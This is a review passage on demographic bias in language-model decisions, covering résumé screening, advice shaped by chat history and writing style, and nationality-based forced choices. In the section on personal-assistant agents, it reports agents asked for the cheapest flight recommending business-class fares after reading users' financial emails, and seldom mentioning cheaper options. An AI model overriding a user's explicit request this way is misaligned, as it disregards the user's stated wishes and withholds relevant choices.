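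Asking the model to explain itself in two or three sentences before deciding did not help. The average gap rose to 7.2 points in both tests, but about as many models improved as got worse, and none of the changes was consistent enough across models to be statistically significant.

Some of these hints may also indicate ability, as a robotics club suggests technical interest. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a further test on four models in which the marked résumé differed from the unmarked one only in its language line. The Chinese-associated version won most often in all four, with gaps from 0.8 points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. The researchers consider this a cleaner comparison because none of the job descriptions required a particular language. But a language can still count as a skill, like the Arabic in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, and Chinese may be especially useful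 in Singapore, where about three quarters of residents are ethnically Chinese. With GPT-5 mini, even the least favoured language line had a win rate of about 76 per cent against the résumé with none. The experiment shows that details left in anonymised résumés change decisions, but it is weaker evidence that ethnicity is the reason.

Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on scores, with minority applicants differing from Anglo applicants by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Three facts help reconcile this with the Singapore result. Language was the strongest hint of ethnicity in Singapore, and it was the same across the Sydney résumés. The Sydney applicants also met every mandatory requirement, so most models shortlisted all of them. Finally, a count of top scores magnifies small differences, because a single point can decide who comes first. Such differences matter more to an employer who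 interviews only the three highest-scoring people out of 200 than to one who uses the score to screen out the clearly unqualified.

Evidence from a system in use also suggests modest effects. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) audited a CV sorter that removes identifying details before scoring. On 300 test CVs, it removed every email address, 87.9 per cent of phone numbers and 96.6 per cent of surnames. The surname figure was measured after a repair, because the audit had found that the name detector missed names with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace". Swapping names that suggested different genders and ethnicities moved a score by only about 0.6 points out of 100, close to the effect of changing the phone number. Masking the applicant's affiliations, which the tool deliberately leaves in, had about twice that effect. The institutions in the test were invented, so the effect could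 be larger with real ones, because a model may recognise their prestige and their names can also signal race.

Tests can overstate how well anonymisation works when only the name distinguishes the male and female versions. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a test set in Japan, removing names eliminated 0.135 of a 0.139-point advantage for women. Without names, the two prompts were identical, so no systematic gap could remain. Real men's and women's résumés differ in many other ways. GPT-4o also refused 42 per cent of the requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

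### Ages and careers the model makes up

A model can also infer facts about a person from their name. When asked for financial advice, it may assume an income, and when asked to write a résumé, it has to assume a whole career. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. The prompts gave 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest.

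The résumés with women's names described people who were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, so statistics don't justify these guesses. The association is common online, however. Guilbeault and colleagues found that women looked younger than men across about 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube.

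The researchers then had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and the increase with age was larger for men, so older men received the highest scores. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. These effects were small, with fitted scores for both sexes roughly between 94 and 98.

The scores are harder to interpret than the invented ages because the model was scoring résumés it had written itself, with different careers for men and women. An older man's résumé may have scored higher because it listed better jobs, in which case the bias entered when the model wrote it. Scoring the same résumé again under a woman's name would show whether the model also judges the same career differently for men and women.

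Invented details like these can undermine anonymisation before an employer receives the résumé. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and several Qwen models write German résumés from identical qualifications under different names. Gender could still be inferred after the résumés were anonymised and their gendered wording was replaced. An applicant who gives a chatbot her name and asks for a résumé may therefore send out text influenced by that name, and the employer's software cannot remove that influence by deleting the name.

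### What a conversation gives away

People who ask a chatbot for advice on their own behalf also reveal things about themselves, often without knowing it. *Beyond PII* (2025) asked participants which personal attributes a model could infer from short texts. Only 8 per cent identified all the inferable attributes, and 14 per cent missed all four. A model can also guess wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six leading models misjudging an author's age, though it used only three texts. If a model mistakes a user for a teenager, the user may get advice suited to a teenager without knowing why.

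*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether this matters for advice. The researchers used 8,011 real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They placed each conversation before a fixed question, such as whether an employee can refuse to let an employer track her phone, as if the same user had gone on to ask it. They designed the questions so that the user's identity should not affect the answer. Because the wording of each question stayed the same, any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation. They tested Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion).

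| Topic | Differences in the answers |
|---|---|
| Medical advice | Both models tended to recommend seeking care more often to non-White users than to White users, except those of mixed ethnicity. Older users received that recommendation less often. |
| Legal rights | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers than men. Compared with White users, Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers and mixed-ethnicity users less favourable ones. |
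| Government benefits | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified. |
| Starting salary | Both models suggested less for non-White users than for White users, and older users also received lower suggestions. Llama 3 suggested more for women than for men. |

The salary differences were small, just over $400 at most. The benefits result is more troubling because the questions included all the information needed to decide eligibility, and gender was not a criterion.

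In the study, Llama 3's answers to nearly half of the 102 medical questions differed by a statistically significant amount between Black and White users. With thousands of conversations, a test can detect a slight change in the probability of a "yes", so this result doesn't mean that half of these users would get a different answer. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is easiest to detect.

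The way people talk may not be the only cause, despite the paper's title. Some users may have stated their age or ethnicity, as Kearney and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the conversations were about personal values or controversial subjects, so groups may also have differed in what they discussed. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so it is hard to separate race from region. The study does establish that an ordinary chat history can change a model's answer to an unrelated factual question, and that the direction of the change differs between groups.

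### The style or the person it suggests

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, isolated writing style more directly. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version used features that linguists find more often in women's language: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was direct and neutral. They then gave both versions to GPT-4 and three smaller models, all old by current standards.

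The requests in the style associated with women generally produced simpler and less formal documents, particularly emails and job applications. This is only partly because the model copies the style of the request. In GPT-4's answers, the readability or vocabulary of the request accounted for at most about a third of the variation in the same feature of the reply. The rewritten requests also differed far more in politeness than the replies did.

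In a second experiment, Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name, and combined each kind of name with each style. The name had no significant effect on any measure, while the style effects were about as large as before, so an audit that changed only the name would have missed them.

The researchers suggest that models may use style as a stand-in for gender and then produce a stereotyped answer. Their result with names makes this less likely. If a model wrote more simply because the user seemed to be a woman, a woman's name should have had some of the same effect. The name may have been too weak a signal, though, because a user may request a letter for somebody else. A classifier the researchers trained on the internal activations of a small Llama model identified the style 99 per cent of the time but the gender of the name only 72 per cent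 of the time, where guessing would give 50.

Another, simpler explanation is that the model was responding to the wording of the requests. In one pair, the first prompt asked the model to compose an email and the second suggested composing it "together". The model answered the first with a finished email and the second with an offer to help and a draft to start from, which is a sensible reply to someone who proposes working together, whatever their gender.

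The woman who receives a plainer job application is worse off whether the model is reacting to her inferred gender or to her writing style, but the remedy differs. If it is reacting to inferred gender, the developer has to stop that inference from affecting the answer. If it is reacting to style, explicitly asking for a formal letter may be enough.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment must vary style and stated identity independently and include versions that state no identity. For example, with no gender stated, a hedged request might produce a letter one school grade simpler than a direct request. If the difference shrinks to 0.3 grades when both requests say the user is a woman, and also when both say the user is a man, then about 0.7 grades of the effect came from guessing the gender and 0.3 from the style itself. If stating the gender doesn't reduce the difference, style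 is the more likely cause. The experiment should also include a rewrite that changes the style just as much but has no link with gender, to check whether any unusual wording would have the same effect.

Existing studies use parts of this design. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) swaps the patient's gender in one version of a clinical case and makes the language more uncertain in another. Researchers can use these versions to compare the two effects, but not to test whether one depends on the other.

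The calculation above also assumes that a stated gender replaces the model's guess, but it may not. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. In some, the user first stated a gender, age, race or social class, then asked about foods, hobbies or other things stereotypically linked with a different group. For example, a man might ask about clothing design. The study used the models' internal activations to measure how they represented the user. For some groups, this representation shifted towards the stereotype despite what the user had said, and for gender the shift occurred in all three models.

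A style effect that remains when the prompt states the user's gender could therefore still come from the model guessing that gender wrongly. Neplenbroek and colleagues shifted the model's internal representation of the user back towards the stated identity. Doing this while varying the style would be a stronger test, because the model's representation of gender would stay the same in both versions. This may be difficult, since Llama's output stayed coherent only within a narrow range of settings when Van Koevering and Field changed its representation of style.

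### An assistant that knows the user's finances

Personal assistants can draw on much more than a user's style, because users connect them to their email, calendars and accounts. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied how this access affects what an assistant recommends in *Et Tu, Brute?*. They tested 13 agents built on GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a catalogue search, before answering. In 325,000 runs, the agents recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. Each catalogue had 200 options at fixed prices, from $91 to $883 for flights and from $85 to $1,350 a month for insurance.

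The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex. They covered every combination of five attributes with two values each: wealthy or short of money, a senior or an entry-level job, good health or a chronic condition, a stable life or a recent upheaval, and a rich or a poor neighbourhood. Each wealthy Alex formed a matched pair with an Alex who differed only in finances.

The agent's access to information about the user varied between runs. In some runs it knew nothing about the user. In others it had the whole profile in its prompt, could look up the attributes one at a time, or could open some or all of ten emails. The emails had the same subject lines for every user but different contents. For example, "Your Annual Tax Filing" showed $847,000 in capital gains for the wealthy Alex and an income of $31,400 for the poor one. The instructions did not tell the agent to consider wealth, and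 it could leave the profile and the emails unread.

Each run ended with five recommendations, whose prices the researchers averaged. They then calculated

- price gap = average price recommended to the 16 wealthy users − average price recommended to the 16 poor users

A gap of $100 means that the agent chose more expensive flights from the same list for wealthy users, not that anyone paid more for the same seat. The table gives the gaps for five of the agents when they could look up the whole profile and when the researchers blocked one attribute. The figures combine requests with no stated preference, requests for the cheapest or the best option, and requests with a price limit.

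| Agent | Flights: full profile | Flights: finances hidden | Flights: job hidden | Insurance per month: full profile | Insurance per month: finances hidden | Insurance per month: job hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $122 | −$14 | $171 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $191 | −$1 | $210 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $284 | −$9 | $317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $217 | −$3 | $246 |
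| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $25 | $56 | −$7 | $77 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where their data were reliable. Most of the gap came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users, not cheaper ones to poor users. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, private information raised the average flight recommendation by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users. For insurance, it raised the average by $172 for wealthy users and lowered it by $14 for poor users.

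GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87 per cent of runs, but its flight gap was only $13. An agent can therefore read about a user's wealth without changing its recommendation much.

### Why hiding one attribute is not enough

Hiding the financial attribute almost closed the gaps, but the experiment's design made this result nearly certain. A wealthy Alex and the poor counterpart had the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood, so with finances hidden the agent had no basis for treating them differently. Real people with executive jobs and expensive homes are usually well off, so an agent could still infer their wealth if a privacy setting hid their finances. The Japanese résumés without names had the same limitation.

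Hiding the user's job increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40 per cent, from $122 to $171 a month, and widened the flight gap for 12 of the 13 models. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents relied more heavily on the remaining financial information. This is plausible because half of the wealthy users had entry-level jobs and half of the poor ones had senior jobs, so hiding the job removed evidence that conflicted with their finances. In real life, where wealthier people usually have more senior jobs, hiding the job might have less effect or none.

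Limiting access to emails could backfire for a similar reason. When the models could see only the subject lines, none had a significant gap. When they could open just two emails, the flight gap was $248 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $175 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the full inbox, it was $59 and $91. Gemini chose to open the two financial emails in 97 per cent of runs, whereas the full inbox also contained eight emails about other things. A user who limits an assistant to a few emails may leave it with the most revealing ones, unless the user chooses which emails it can open.

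### When the user asks for the cheapest option

When asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users. In one example from the study, an agent asked for the most affordable fare recommended a $91 economy ticket when it had no personal information about the user. When it had access to the user's data, it found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket.

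Other models followed the request much more closely. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, even though Opus had the largest flight gap overall. When an agent did recommend a more expensive flight, it seldom mentioned that a cheaper one was available. Stating a limit, such as "under $200", brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can afford, which is harder to do with a dollar limit.

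Tailoring to wealth is easier to defend when the user asks only for "a flight". A wealthy traveller may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and a poor one would gain little from a list of business-class tickets. The study had no real users, so it cannot show whether the recommendations would suit actual travellers.

The effect of a user's wealth also depends on the product. Agents tended to give wealthier users insurance with lower deductibles, the amounts a patient must pay before the insurer contributes. Wealth is a weak reason for this, because a rich person can more easily afford a large medical bill. A chronic condition would be a better reason. Agents also tended to suggest higher-ranked doctoral programmes to wealthier users and fully funded ones to poorer users. Information about funding helps an applicant with little money, but she loses out if the list omits a stronger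 programme that would also have funded her.

Once the user has asked for the cheapest flight, her wealth doesn't affect which of the 200 flights is the right answer. If her emails suggest she would enjoy a better seat, the agent can offer one as an alternative but still put the $91 ticket first.

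## Choosing between people from different countries

A job or research grant goes to one applicant at the expense of the others, whereas an assistant can recommend the same $91 flight to many users. A model that treats applicants alike when it sees them one at a time may therefore still favour some of them when it has to choose. Researchers test this with a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two people or options, with no ties allowed.

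### When only one request can be granted

AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor who receives emails from strangers asking for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot, each model handled one request at a time, from someone in a richer or a poorer country. Every model approved every request, so the pilot could not reveal a preference for either group.

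The researchers then put two requests in each prompt and told the model it could grant only one. For example, a PhD candidate from Ethiopia and one from Sweden might ask for the same article. Following a published list, the researchers paired each of 32 countries in the "Global North" with each of 80 in the "Global South", common labels for the richer and poorer parts of the world, to make 2,560 pairs. They gave each model every pair in both orders, for all three kinds of request and four academic ranks, or about 61,000 prompts per model.

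The table shows how often each model chose the requester from the Global South. The figures for each order are medians over the 12 combinations of request and rank, and the last column is a mean.

| Model | North listed first | South listed first | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 92.0% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 92.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 81.0% | 74.8% |
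| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 51.9% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3% | 20.4% | 14.9% |

The three large commercial models favoured the Global South, and the two small open models favoured the Global North. The study cannot separate the effects of size, safety training and training data, because the two groups probably differ in all three. The small models' results matter in practice because these models can run on a laptop or phone, so they are well suited to use as a private email assistant.

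The set-up imitates an experiment in which academics were less likely to send paywalled articles to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German ones. The large models tend to show the opposite preference, much as Claude 2.0 reversed the racial pattern that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. The comparison is loose because the academics answered single emails instead of choosing between two people.

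Two features of the prompt probably encouraged the models to use nationality. The scarcity was artificial, since a professor can email the article to both people. The prompt also told the model to analyse both individuals and avoid an arbitrary decision, but they differed only in their country, so a model that followed this instruction could hardly ignore nationality. The results therefore show which way each model leans when it has little else to go on, but not how readily it would use nationality in an ordinary decision.

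Claude refused to choose between the two people in 3.3 per cent of its responses, typically explaining that a choice based only on nationality would be discrimination. In nearly all the others, it chose one of them on that basis.

### The order of the options

A model that always picked the first person listed would choose the Southern requester in every South-first prompt and in no North-first prompt. It would average 50 per cent, the same as a model that chose at random. Researchers therefore run each pair in both orders.

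Llama chose the first person in 95 per cent of prompts that listed the Northern requester first, and in 55 per cent of those that listed the Southern requester first. Every pair appeared in both orders, so order must have decided about half the pairs, with Llama picking whoever came first both times in roughly 50 to 55 per cent of them. In another 40 to 45 per cent, it must have picked the Northern requester both times. An auditor who always listed the Northern requester first would have reported an overwhelming preference for the North, and one who always listed the Southern requester first would have reported a slight preference for the South.

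The order in which options are listed can also create an apparent preference when there are more than two. AlDahoul and colleagues ran a second test in which four people from the same country, each of a different academic rank, asked for the same thing. The five models chose the undergraduate in 355 of 8,288 decisions, and the undergraduate was listed first in 353 of those. Under one ordering, Gemma picked option B every time. GPT-4o, by contrast, chose the PhD candidate in all but one of its 1,568 decisions, whatever the order.

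### The regional label or the country's income

The Global South includes poor countries such as Ethiopia and rich ones such as Qatar, so a model that prefers people from the Global South could be responding to the region or to poverty. The large models' choices suggest that they respond to poverty. They picked requesters from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda in nearly every comparison, whereas GPT-4o picked those from Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait only 24 to 31 per cent of the time.

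To test this, AlDahoul and colleagues fitted a regression to each model's choices:

- ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log₁₀(GDP of Southern country / GDP of Northern country) + c × order

Here P is the probability of choosing the Southern requester, and GDP is per person. When the two countries have equal incomes, the logarithm of the ratio is 0, so the constant a gives the model's choice, averaged over the two orders. If only income mattered, P would be 50 per cent at equal incomes. The table compares this estimate with the overall one, also adjusted for order.

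| Model | Southern requester chosen, overall | At equal income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 11% | 11% |

Income explains most of the large models' preference for the South. Making a Southern country ten times richer cut the odds of choosing its requester by a factor of nine or ten. If Claude chose someone from a poor country 90 per cent of the time, it would choose someone from a country ten times richer only about half the time. Income did not significantly affect either small model's choices, and both small models still favoured the North when incomes were equal.

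The estimates at equal income are less certain than the overall ones. The Southern country was richer in only 6.3 per cent of comparisons, so the equal-income estimate depends on relatively few pairs and on the assumed shape of the curve. In addition, all three large models, when asked, classified Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Hong Kong, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Taiwan as Northern, while the list counts them as Southern. Most of these are fairly rich, so they probably supply many of the comparisons near equal income. In those comparisons, the "Southern" requester comes from a country that the model would classify as Northern, so the test is weak evidence of how the model responds to the label.

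A country's name can be ambiguous. Georgia was one of only two Southern countries that Gemma chose more than half the time. In 40 per cent of those cases, its stated reason was that the requester was close to the university, which suggests that it often treated Georgia as the American state.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe helping the poorer country's researcher as a defensible way to break a tie. This makes most sense for a paywalled article, because researchers in poor countries often lack journal subscriptions. But national income is only a proxy for journal access. A student at a badly funded American college may have no access to the journal, while a scientist at an international institute in Kenya has access through work. The professor could ask both people whether they can already get the article.

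The large models' preference was weakest for the CV, which no library subscription would provide. This fits the idea that the models were responding to need. However, the CV prompt was also the only one that explained why the requesters wanted the document, and that explanation could have made nationality matter less.

### Varying every attribute at once

Real applicants seldom differ only in nationality. In a discrete choice experiment, the model chooses between two people who differ in many ways, with each attribute drawn at random so that a difference between countries cannot come from education or experience. A regression then estimates how much each attribute adds to a person's score. The usual rule, called a logit model, turns scores into choices:

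- probability of choosing person 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Suppose being Canadian instead of Nigerian adds 0.2 to the score and having a job offer adds 3. If both applicants have an offer, or neither does, the model chooses the Canadian 55 per cent of the time. If only the Canadian has an offer, the figure is 96 per cent, and if only the Nigerian has one, it is 6 per cent. With 100 pairs of each type, the Canadian wins 55 + 55 + 96 + 6 = 212 times out of 400, or 53 per cent. The overall gap is therefore 6 points, compared with 10 points among applicants who are otherwise equal, because when only one applicant has a job offer, the offer usually outweighs nationality. The regression can recover the original scores of 0.2 and 3 from the pattern of choices.

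*Digital Gatekeepers* used this method on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It repeated an earlier experiment in which people played US immigration officials, and gave each model 10,000 random pairs of applicants described by nine attributes. The applicants came from ten countries, with India as the baseline. These are some of the estimated scores:

| Attribute | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Germany | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
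| From France | 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| From Poland | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| From Sudan | −0.32 | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| From Somalia | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.13 |
| From Iraq | −0.63 | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| Male | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.52 |
| Has a contract with a US employer | 0.61 | 2.37 | 4.39 |

The scores are easiest to compare within a column, because less consistent choices make all of a chooser's scores smaller. GPT-4 would choose an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Indian 59 per cent of the time. It would choose an applicant with a job contract 99 per cent of the time over an otherwise identical one who planned to look for work after arriving. If the Indian had the contract and the Iraqi did not, it would choose the Iraqi under 2 per cent of the time. Gender affected GPT-4's choices more than any of the countries did, and it would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man 63 per cent of the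 time.

Five of the nine country scores were statistically significant for GPT-4, so the study's finding that most were not holds for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. Even the significant scores were small compared with those for qualifications and job plans.

The study also asked both models about the countries directly, and their answers did not match their choices. When ranking the countries, they rated Germany and France highly for their stable economies and education, and put Poland lower. They also suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. But in GPT-4's choices, Iraq scored highest, and Poland scored above Germany and France.

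The interview may have produced the judgements it was meant to uncover, because a model asked to rank countries with no applicant to consider has little to draw on except common associations with their names. The averages could also hide opposite effects. For example, GPT-4 might favour Iraqis fleeing persecution and reject Iraqis looking for better jobs, but the study did not estimate such combinations. GPT-4's direct answers were more prejudiced than its choices between applicants, whereas in the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o made almost no distinctions when asked directly but large ones when playing characters. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model's stated views overstate or understate the differences in its decisions.

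### Exchange rates between lives

A forced choice between two people shows which one a model prefers, but not by how much. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the strength of the preference by varying the number of people on each side. For example, if a model is equally likely to choose saving ten Americans or saving one Japanese person, its exchange rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life.

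The method starts with many forced choices between pairs of outcomes. In the conference version of the study, Mazeika and colleagues put each question to the model 20 times, ten in each order. They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it. The utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of preferring outcome x to outcome y is

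- P = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the choices. For each country, the researchers next fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

- U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of people at which their curves give the same utility. If both curves have the same slope a, the rate is e^((difference in b) / a).

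By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the blogger Arctotherium, ranks the 11 nationalities in the test from most to least valued: Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. GPT-4o valued a Nigerian life about 20 times as much as an American one. The order is close to a ranking from the poorest country to the richest, so GPT-4o may be treating nationality as a sign of need, as it seems to do with requests for articles, but nobody has repeated the equal-income test on choices between lives.

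Across a set of 500 varied outcomes, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92 per cent of the GPT-4o choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, compared with 50 per cent for simulated random answers. This consistency does not make the exchange rates reliable, because the formula can turn a mild preference into an extreme rate. Suppose a model prefers saving one Japanese person to saving one American about three times in four, which corresponds to a difference in b of 0.46 if each variance is 0.25. If the slope a is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.6 to 1. If the slope is 0.2, it is 10 to 1. A low slope means that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choice, so a large exchange rate can reflect that weak effect more than a strong preference about nationality.

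The rates also depend heavily on wording. The model had to choose which state of the world it would prefer, but the prompt didn't state what happened to the people in the other option. A critic reran the released code with each option listing both the people saved and the people who died. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, but the ranking of Nigeria, Japan and the United States stayed the same.

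The critic argued that the original question was closer to asking which piece of news is better. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is good, but the same news about someone in the United States is more ambiguous, because malaria is rare there and the case might point to an outbreak. The study's first author replied that the team had meant to compare states of the world, and that he considered "valuing lives" a fair description of the results. He added that letting the model reason before it answered brought the rates much closer to one to one. GPT-4o seems to have favoured people from poorer countries in these tests, but the ten-to-one figure came from one way of asking the question.

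### Adding a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the preference came from forcing a choice. They had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries in every possible pair and in both directions, using two scales. Every point on the four-point scale favoured one side, while the five-point scale had "no preference" in the middle. On the four-point scale, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. On the five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all the countries got the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent values came largely from the question format.

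Mazeika and colleagues argue that a forced choice can also represent indifference. When they offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. GPT-4o therefore seems to answer "A" when it values the options about equally. Averaging the two orders records those answers as a 50–50 split. For many models, averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between two nationalities, the measured exchange rate should have been one to one.

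The two results are compatible if the model has a lean that appears only when it must choose. Someone may sincerely regard two applicants as equal and still break the tie the same way every time. A neutral answer can also come from a rule learned in training, such as never ranking lives by nationality, which suppresses a preference without removing it. For example, the commercial model Jev's probabilities leaned towards the stereotype even when it declined to choose.

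But a tie-breaker can't explain the exchange rates. Someone who used nationality only to break ties would always save the larger group, even if it were larger by just one person. Khan and colleagues did not calculate exchange rates, and their result doesn't show what GPT-4o would do if asked to choose between ten Americans and one Japanese person, with a neutral answer available. Asking it to make that choice would test the claim of unequal value more directly than either study does.

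Neutral answers are common when models may give them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48 to 100 per cent. The researchers then ranked the values using each model's decisive answers, and checked whether this ranking matched the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas.

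The rank correlation between the two tests for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2 when both forced a choice, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about the values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, apparently because this removed weak preferences and left the ones that guide behaviour. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few decisive choices to support a ranking.

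These comparisons involved values, not nationalities, but they suggest how to report a test that compares people from different countries. An auditor can run the test with and without a neutral option, then report how often the model gave a neutral answer and which nationalities it favoured when it had to choose. Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers to build their rankings, but in a fairness audit those answers are part of the result, because a model that calls two applicants equal 95 per cent of the time is very different from one that never does.

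### Which real decisions force a choice

Choosing one person for a job, or one project for a grant, resembles a forced choice because somebody has to lose. Even then, the candidates usually differ in ways that matter more than nationality, as the job contract did for GPT-4. A test with identical candidates is therefore most informative about close decisions, such as the last place on a shortlist. It also assumes that the organisation has to choose, but a grant committee can ask both applicants for more information, split the money or draw lots. The model should be able to recommend any option the organisation's staff have. Otherwise, the test will overstate how often nationality decides the outcome.

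Many other decisions do not require choosing between people. A shop can refund every customer with a faulty kettle, and a benefits office can pay everyone who meets the conditions. Yes-or-no tests like those of Tamkin and colleagues suit these cases better. A student who asks where to study wants help choosing between universities, so there is no need to compare students. In a trust game, a player decides how much money to entrust to a partner. The partner's nationality may affect the amount, but the player is still judging only one person.

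Choosing between lives by nationality is less like ordinary advice. The closest real case is an aid agency dividing a budget between countries, but the agency would know how many people each programme could help and at what cost. Poverty would also be a proper reason for the agency's decision, but not for a hospital's decision about whom to treat first.

Some organisations choose between people without having the model compare them. An employer, for example, may have the model score each applicant separately, then interview only the three with the highest scores. Asking the model to compare the applicants directly could produce a different shortlist. Khan and colleagues had five models judge pairs of cover letters rewritten to suggest opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models rated each letter separately, the differences tended to cluster near zero,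 but direct comparisons produced more extreme preferences. The average preference differed significantly between the two methods for three of the six cultural dimensions. An employer should therefore test the model using the same method it uses to select applicants.

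## Advice to users of different ages, nationalities and genders

When someone asks a chatbot how to invest or what salary to request, it replies with several paragraphs rather than a yes-or-no answer or a choice between candidates. Researchers have to decide what to measure in those paragraphs, and their decision limits which differences they can find.

### Turning advice into data

The simplest way to measure advice is to extract a number from it. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.2 advises a 22-year-old earning $29,480 a year. Its advice was to save or invest 15 to 30 per cent, with the reassurance that even $50 to $200 a month would be fine, and to pay off expensive debt first. A second model converted this into savings of $6,633 for the year, which is 22.5 per cent of the salary, the midpoint of the range. That number omits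 the reassurance about small amounts and the advice about debt. If a man and a woman got the same range but only one got the reassurance, the extracted numbers would be the same.

Researchers can also record which universities, investments or job benefits each answer recommends. This keeps more of the content, but not how much the answer emphasizes each item. A simple keyword count also doesn't distinguish "buy shares" from "avoid shares".

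To measure tone, software counts hedging words such as "might", or estimates how hard the text is to read. A common formula is

- Flesch reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

where a higher score means easier text. Such measures take no account of whether the advice is any good. A language model can judge tone in context instead, but it may have biases of its own.

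Questions with a known answer provide the clearest evidence that a model serves some users worse than others, because a wrong answer helps nobody. But few requests for advice have a single right answer, so tests of accuracy usually use exam questions instead.

### Real people's questions and simulated lifetimes

Researchers usually write the test questions themselves. Choukhmane and colleagues instead surveyed a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults and kept 952 responses. Each person wrote three messages to a chatbot, describing their finances, asking how much to spend over the coming year, and asking how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34 per cent included a dollar amount.

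To find out where the advice would lead, the researchers simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Each simulated year had four steps:

1. The program drew messages written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced any personal figures with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 answered in at most 200 words.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and put into four kinds of investment.
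4. The program drew that year's pay changes, possible job loss and investment returns, which determined the person's finances for the next year.

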